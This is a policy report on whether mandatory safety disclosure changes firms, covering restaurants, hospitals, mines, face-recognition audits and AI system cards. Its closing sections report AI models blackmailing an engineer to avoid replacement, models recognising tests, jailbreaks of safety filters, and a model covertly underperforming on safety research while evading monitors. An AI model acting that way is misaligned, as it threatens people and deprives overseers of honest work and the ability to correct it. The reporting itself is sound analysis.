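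The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analysis that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not patients' medical records. These organisations collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. In a 2019 report, the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The 80% figure is based on the hospitals' opinions rather than a measured fall in injuries.

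The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. A similar privilege for AI could fail in the same way, because SB 53 and the other state laws already require developers to prepare some safety documents. To prevent this, Congress or the states would have to state explicitly that the privilege covers required documents.

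Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan Health System took a different approach. When its care injured a patient, it investigated, told the patient what had happened and offered compensation if it was at fault. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the programme was fully in place, using records from 1995 to 2007.

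| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. Disclosure did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared, but the study cannot prove that disclosure caused the fall in costs. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and it had no comparison hospitals. Michigan also requires most patients to give notice about six months before they sue, which gave the hospital time to investigate and settle.

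Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later studied similar programmes at four Massachusetts hospitals, using comparison hospitals, and found smaller effects. The programmes improved the trend in new claims and legal costs at some of the four and worsened liability at none. Legal protection for apologies alone seems to do less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. The laws did not reduce malpractice risk for surgeons, and non-surgeons were more likely to be sued where the laws applied.

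The Michigan results are evidence about disclosing to the injured person, rather than the public, and paying valid claims early. An AI developer could try both without new legislation when it knows who was injured and has the conversation logs, as OpenAI does in several of the suicide cases. This would be much harder if someone used its model for an attack, because the developer might not know who the victims were.

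## Whether published safety scores changed firms in other industries

Legislators who offer developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure assume that publishing safety results makes companies safer. The AI laws are too new to test this, but restaurants, hospitals, mines and factories have had to publish safety records for decades. The best studies compare firms that a new disclosure law covers with similar firms that it does not cover, and measure how much more the covered firms change. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and critics usually challenge that assumption.

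### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest health inspection, starting on January 16, 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the scores. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their numerical score.

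Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, among restaurants that had to display their cards, revenue rose 5.7% for those with an A grade, which was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant. It rose 0.7% for those with a B and fell 1% for those with a C.

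Scores could have risen without kitchens becoming cleaner, because inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions in Los Angeles fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. This result made Los Angeles the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

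Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this 20% fall probably had another cause. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to health departments. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from one big egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant rules. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it too had introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect.

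They also found a fault in the original calculation. Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an additional comparison. If F is the change in foodborne admissions and D the change in other digestive admissions, both in logarithms, the effect of the grades should be:

effect = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

But Jin and Leslie's model assumed that admissions for foodborne and other illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when foodborne admissions were falling and the others were rising. Ho and colleagues ran the calculation with a shared trend and with separate trends, using the rest of Southern California as the comparison.

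| Assumption and type of illness | Change in Los Angeles | Change in the rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trend: foodborne | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Shared trend: other digestive | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Separate trends: foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Separate trends: other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is a fall of about a quarter (−0.28) with a shared trend, but is indistinguishable from zero (0.02) with separate trends. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the whole state, they still found a smaller fall in the original data, but it disappeared once they counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

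Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in illness in Los Angeles is still clear when compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in the rest of Southern California, which would hide the effect in a regional comparison. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and illness had been falling since 1994, four years before the first grade card. If the effect had spread outwards, illness should also have fallen first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, but it fell at the same time in both. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is more convincing, and Jin and Leslie had by then accepted that a calculation with separate trends is more trustworthy. A randomised trial of restaurant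 grades in King County, Washington, which Handan-Nader and Ho published with Becky Elias in 2020, also found no appreciable effect on illness.

The evidence that fewer people became ill is now weak, but there is still good evidence that the grades changed where people ate, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. An AI developer's published scores could similarly improve and attract customers without its models doing less harm.

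Los Angeles also provides a partial test of the unravelling prediction. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to display their grade cards. Scores in those places rose by 3.9%, nearly as much as under compulsory display. Jin and Leslie warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because restaurants probably expected the rule to reach them soon. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Those restaurants already had an official grade and could publish it at almost no cost. An AI developer has more reason to stay silent, because it must pay for its own tests and publishing the results may give plaintiffs evidence.

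### Heart-surgery report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published rates for individual surgeons. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons examining a patient can see warning signs that are not in the states' data.

Suppose a hospital has 100 heart patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 2% of them die after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, and 20% of them die with surgery and 30% without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 5.6 patients die on average and its published death rate is 5.6%. If it turns away the 20 very ill patients, its published rate falls to 2%, but 7.6 patients die. Perfectly adjusting the published rate for how ill patients are would remove the hospital's reason to turn them away, but imperfect adjustment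 leaves some of it.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for signs that report cards led doctors to avoid sicker patients. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, which covered about 1.8 million elderly heart-attack patients and nearly a million elderly bypass patients. Heart-attack patients were a useful comparison because doctors can choose who has bypass surgery but not who has a heart attack. Relative to the trend in other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery, while heart-attack patients did not. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons had said that the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

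Heart-attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass, but the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the previous year. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Healthier patients gained little, and hospitals spent more on both groups. The evidence that more of the sicker patients died was weaker, because it was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

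Earlier studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery fell when the state published death rates. Dranove and colleagues got the same result when they counted only patients who had the operation, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attributed the fall to hospitals operating on healthier patients, so the published rate alone would have made the policy look successful.

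The main objection is that heart care in New York and Pennsylvania may already have been changing differently from care elsewhere. When Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states as the comparison, the rise in spending was no longer significant, but the harm to sicker patients still was. They also cautioned that they had studied at most the first four years, and that poor surgeons might later improve or stop operating. Some effects were good. Teaching hospitals, which they took to be the better ones, treated more of the sickest heart-attack patients. They suggested that states report results for everyone with an illness, instead of everyone who has a particular operation, to make it harder for hospitals to choose their patients.

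An AI developer has a similar choice, because it decides which requests its model will answer. It could lower its harmful-answer rate by having the model refuse every medical question, but its users would then look for advice from worse sources. Publishing the refusal rate for legitimate requests as well, as Anthropic does for its election tests, reduces the incentive to refuse them.

### Mine records in financial reports

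After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Senator Jay Rockefeller added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. The section requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths. They must also report within four business days if an inspector issues an order over an imminent danger. The federal mine-safety agency had published its records of inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000, so the law mainly changed where people could read this information.

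In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies that had to disclose mine-safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at the covered mines, and injuries fell by 13% more. Labour productivity at covered coal mines also fell, by an amount worth about 0.9% of revenue.

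The new filings seem to have influenced companies through their investors. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly to an order in a company filing than to one that appeared only on the agency's website. The website listed each mine separately and attracted few visitors, whereas a filing combined the records of all a company's mines under its name. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers calling SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community".

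Congress passed the law because of a disaster, so public anger might have pushed large companies to improve without it. Christensen and colleagues tested for this and found that the covered mines and the others had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law passed. Both groups had also reacted in the same way to a 2006 mine-safety law, which followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Companies report their own injuries, so some may have under-reported them once investors were watching. But government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell too, without a rise in the less serious citations that companies did not have to disclose. This study provides the best evidence in this section that publication made people safer.

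AI developers that sell shares to the public will file the same kinds of report. Anthropic's prospectus describes its safety risks in words, but the mine owners had to report counts that investors could compare. Requiring comparable counts of serious AI incidents in financial reports might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one at first, because a citation can lead to a fine or close a mine, while most AI failures do not yet cost the developer much.

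### Toxic releases

A 1986 US law, passed after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the reports since 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list for the whole period fell by nearly half.

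The evidence that publication caused this fall, which supporters of disclosure often cite, is weaker than in the mine study. The rule covered large manufacturers across the country at once, which left no good comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA was running a voluntary programme to cut emissions of some of the same chemicals. The evidence on investors is better. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that listed companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry.

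Those are reported emissions, however, and factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from EPA air monitors, which did not always confirm the large drops that factories had reported. Factories can also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might be due to this rule.

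AI developers can similarly leave the public record by releasing a series of changes that are each too small to require a new transparency report under the state laws.

### The California report's historical argument

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), whose recommendations shaped SB 53, argues that disclosure can strengthen companies' incentives by protecting consumers, drawing on industry's expertise and crediting the companies with the best safety practices. It concludes from the history of consumer products and energy that governments do well to use what companies know while checking their claims independently, an approach it calls "trust but verify". It also recommends whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release.

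One argument for using historical cases is that the science of evaluating AI is immature. Medicine can rely on randomised trials, but a government that waited for that kind of proof about AI might act too late. Historical cases can show how things go wrong. Tobacco companies, for example, had internal research linking smoking to cancer for years while they publicly denied the link. Their conduct shows that a company that measures a danger will not always warn its customers.

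History is much less useful for estimating how often disclosure helps, or by how much. Historians mostly study concealment that ended in scandal, because those cases left court records and leaked memos. Companies that privately found and fixed a fault get less attention, as do companies that published their results and went on causing harm. A single case also rarely shows what would have happened under a different rule, which makes it even easier to misread than evidence with a comparison group. The restaurant grades had a comparison group, and researchers and officials still credited them for about 15 years with a fall in illness that probably had another cause.

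The California group's conclusion depends on both publication and independent checking, and the industry studies support that combination better than they support publication alone. Legislators dropped audits from SB 53, so California has less verification than the group's conclusion requires.

Reviews of disclosure research are also more cautious than the historical argument. A 2014 review by George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman, which Ho and colleagues quote, found a "paucity of data" showing that mandatory disclosure works, and treated the Los Angeles grades as a leading exception. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviews research on social and environmental reporting by US companies. It distinguishes informing investors about what affects a company's value from informing everyone else about what the company does to them. The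 risk section of a prospectus has the first aim, and SB 53 has the second. The mine rule also had the second aim but used documents written for investors, and it worked because some investors cared about miners and others feared the cost of an unsafe mine.

### When publication improves conduct

The studies suggest that publication works best when the figures are comparable, someone other than the company checks them, the audience can act on them, and the company cannot easily improve them without becoming safer. The table applies these conditions to each industry and to AI.

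| Published figure | Who produces it | Who can act on it | How it can improve without more safety | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | County inspectors | Diners | Lenient inspectors | No reliable fall in illness |
| Bypass death rate | The state, from hospital records | Patients and referring doctors | Turning away sicker patients | Sicker patients did worse |
| Mine citations and injuries | Inspectors (citations), companies (injuries) | Investors | Under-reporting injuries | 13% fewer injuries |
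| Toxic releases | Factories | Investors and neighbours | Changing estimates, or falling below the reporting threshold | Air monitors did not always confirm the falls |
| AI safety score | The developer | Business customers and investors | Training for the test, or choosing easier tests | Not yet measured |

Most AI safety scores cannot be compared between developers, because developers write their own sets of harmful requests, decide how many attempts an attacker gets, and grade the replies by their own rules. A 2% failure rate from one company may describe a safer or a more dangerous model than a 5% rate from another. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors, by contrast, deducted the same points for the same violation in every kitchen, and diners needed to understand only a letter grade. Comparisons between one developer's own models are more reliable if the test stays the same, but Anthropic's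 Transparency Hub covers different topics for different models.

AI safety scores have few outside checks. By contrast, inspectors visited Los Angeles restaurants unannounced about twice a year, and federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Outside organisations test some AI models before release, but developers invite them and control what they can see. The Illinois audits will cover compliance, but the law does not require auditors to repeat the safety tests. Even official inspectors can be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's 2012 study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, identified serious problems with grading, which the Transparency Policy Project summarises as inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scores between inspectors in New York.

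Some users of AI models can act on published safety scores. A business that buys access to a model can run its own trial and switch supplier after a bad score, much as a diner can avoid a restaurant with a C for hygiene. How easily people can see the score also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) found that when Yelp showed hygiene scores on San Francisco restaurants' pages, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A failure rate in the middle of a long system card is public but hard to use, like the information on the mine agency's website before 2010. People who may become victims of a cyberattack or a weapon cannot protect themselves by changing chatbot, so they depend on investors, insurers or officials to act for them.

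The greatest weakness of AI safety scores is that developers can manipulate them. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie warned that organisations may change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria are poor. This happened with cigarettes. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission published tar and nicotine figures from a standard smoking machine, which gave smokers official numbers they could easily compare and act on. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in their filters, which diluted the smoke the machine measured. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply, and the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

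AI developers could do something similar without intending to deceive anyone. If they train a model on requests that resemble a public test, its score will improve more than its behaviour in ordinary use. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software ran the engine cleanly only when it detected the official emissions test, and the fraud came to light after outside researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to measure live conversations, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Such figures are harder to improve by training for a test, but outsiders cannot check them because only the developer can see the conversations.

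Counts of serious incidents may be the AI measurement most like mine citations, because people outside the company often see the incidents too. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI did, and families of chatbot users often have the whole conversation. If a developer left such cases out of its published count, the people it had harmed could contradict it. Developers would still need a common definition of an incident. They would also need to adjust for use, for example by reporting incidents per million conversations, or the developer with the most customers would look the most dangerous.

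## Whether publication has changed AI developers

Developers of large AI models have published safety results for only a few years, and nobody has measured the effects as carefully as researchers did in mining. The closest comparison is with an older kind of AI that guesses whether a face in a photograph belongs to a man or a woman.

### An audit that named companies

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament from countries chosen to include enough women and darker-skinned people. All three products made mistakes most often on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and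 Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
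| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66 days. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. Amazon's software misclassified the gender of nearly a third of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

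Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved a lot during the year from a worse starting point. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so it probably caused at least some of the improvement. The companies improved without having the photographs, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not released.

IBM then tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The results differed mainly because IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. A company can therefore choose which answers to count and publish an accurate error rate that is a fifth of what an outsider would find.

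The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested several products in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then an audit had also named Amazon, which had released a new version of its product. On guessing gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. On guessing age, which nobody had audited, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of more than 29 points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that outsiders publicly test.

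These results are now mostly of historical interest. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling face recognition to the police. Microsoft withdrew the gender and age features in 2022. The US standards agency NIST tests related software that matches one photograph to another, and its *FRTE Demographics* page lists error rates by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. Police still arrest people because of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026. The 2017 audit tested a different feature, so the fixes it prompted did little for people harmed by false matches.

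### New York City's hiring law

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the companies' products without needing permission. New York City took a different approach in July 2023, when Local Law 144 began requiring employers to publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants. An employer must pay an independent auditor each year to compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio must publish it but can keep using the software.

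Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 required notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The law covers software only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test, so two companies could use the same product and reach opposite conclusions. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such software, that it thinks the law does not apply, or that it is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said they were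 not covered. One said it used the software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors who were interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many products on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with two ratios below 0.8 but took it down before the students began their search.

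Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have told some employers that breaking the city law was safer than publishing evidence of discrimination. This is an inference, as neither study documents a lawyer giving that advice. The advice would make financial sense, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal rule protects an employer from being sued over an audit that the city forced it to publish. Employers are more likely to keep a bad score private when it can be used in court, as Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure would predict.

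Weak enforcement further reduced the risk of not publishing. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York State's Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper recommends that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which would keep any newly discovered faults out of public view.

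The law did change some companies' behaviour in private. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients often began by denying that their software could be biased. Some gave the auditors more data once the first results showed a problem. One auditor said the work had made staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI. According to the same interviews, the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily have picked records that produced excellent scores.

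The state laws on frontier AI share some of these features. Developers decide whether a new model is different enough to need its own report, and a published risk assessment can later help a plaintiff. But there are only a handful of large developers, and journalists and campaigners look at all of them. Outsiders noticed that the card for GPT-5.4 Pro was missing, while an employer that posts no audit is easier to overlook because it is one of thousands.

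### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running attempt to measure openness among AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues began in October 2023. Each developer gets one point for each of 100 items it has made public, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, the results of its safety tests and how many people use the model. Six developers have been in all three editions.

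| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The researchers changed their method each time, so the averages are hard to compare. In 2023 they searched for public information about ten developers. In 2024 they kept the same 100 questions but asked 14 developers to answer them in a report, which the index then published. Part of the rise in the average from 37 to 58 came from this change, since developers could point to facts that a search might have missed. But each developer also disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions on average, which is fairly direct evidence that a public ranking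 can get companies to disclose more.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers rewrote many of the questions and made them harder. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, which scored poorly. Where a developer did not submit a report, the researchers compiled one from public sources. Some of the fall in 2025 is therefore due to a harder test, but that cannot explain why Meta dropped from first of the six to last while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. It was still possible to do well that year, as IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

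The 2025 edition found developers most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Information about use and effects matters most for safety, because outsiders cannot measure these for themselves.

The index measures transparency, so it sensibly gives a developer the same point for publishing a terrible test result as for publishing a good one. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is safe. IBM's 95 means that customers can look up a lot about its models, but it is no reason to think that those models harm fewer people than the models of Anthropic, which scored 46.

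### System cards before and after SB 53

Voluntary promises did not reliably lead companies to publish safety documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. In 2025, all three released models with a late model card or none.

| Model | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as an experimental version | Short card about three weeks later |
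| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None. OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card about six weeks later |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card at launch |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Card at launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None of its own |

Google and xAI became more punctual after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and before it took effect in January 2026. They may have been preparing for the law, but they were also under other pressure. That summer, sixty British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, safety researchers at rival companies had publicly criticized xAI over Grok 4, and the EU's Code of Practice had appeared. Because these events were only months apart, nobody can say how much of the change was due to SB 53.

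SB 53 has probably done more to set a minimum for reluctant companies than to make open ones more open. xAI now has a card for its models and a published framework, which it did not reliably have before, although the framework is the vague one that Bullock criticised. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages in May 2025, long before any law required one. The one clear omission in the table after the law took effect was by OpenAI, which had been publishing detailed cards for years.

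### Grades for safety frameworks

Outside groups also grade what developers promise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found a median of 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice found at any of its rivals would score 54%, so most of the companies could do much better by copying one another. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, although audit departments are common in other industries. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

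The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a broader set of safety practices. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Both rankings rely heavily on published documents, and both place Anthropic at the top without a very high score.

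Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' safety promises had become weaker over time, and that companies often gave no clear justification. This is evidence against the idea that grades and publicity make developers safer. Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI added a provision saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

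Anthropic now tells the public more about the risks it is taking, but gives a weaker assurance that it will stop training if those risks are too high. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised since 2023 that the company would not train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The same revision introduced the regular risk reports. Whether the added disclosure is worth the weaker commitment depends on whether anyone can use the reports to make Anthropic change course, and under US law no official can order it to stop training a model because of what a risk report contains.

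### Did published results make models safer?

In a few cases, a developer has published a poor safety result and later reported a better one. The system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, working at a fictional company, learned that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The next month Anthropic published a similar experiment on models from several developers, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never used blackmail.

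Anthropic knew about the result first and would have wanted to fix it anyway. Publication did let other developers and researchers run the test themselves. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising a scenario that had become famous. This would resemble what happened with face analysis, where companies did best on the task that outsiders had made well known.

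OpenAI's experience with factual errors is similar. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of the earlier o1. The press covered this widely. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, had an error rate 65% lower than o3's. Customers dislike invented facts, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to reduce errors whether or not it published the figure.

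The clearest cases of a finding leading to a repair involve private access. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Publication came later and played no part in the repair, though it did tell the public that the testing had happened.

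Developers have sometimes held back a release because of test results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because tests showed it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The system card explained the decision, but a developer could have made the same decision without publishing anything.

Developers also stop reporting some results. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a "medium" risk for persuasion, the highest rating it gave the model in any category. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and its guidance on model behaviour. OpenAI argued reasonably that persuasion did not fit a framework about catastrophic harm, and there is no evidence that the published rating led to the change. But later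 system cards no longer had to include a persuasion rating, so readers could no longer follow it from model to model.

### Disclosures against interest

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, an unflattering report about its own model. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference.

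OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and the company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. But the model hid its poor effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

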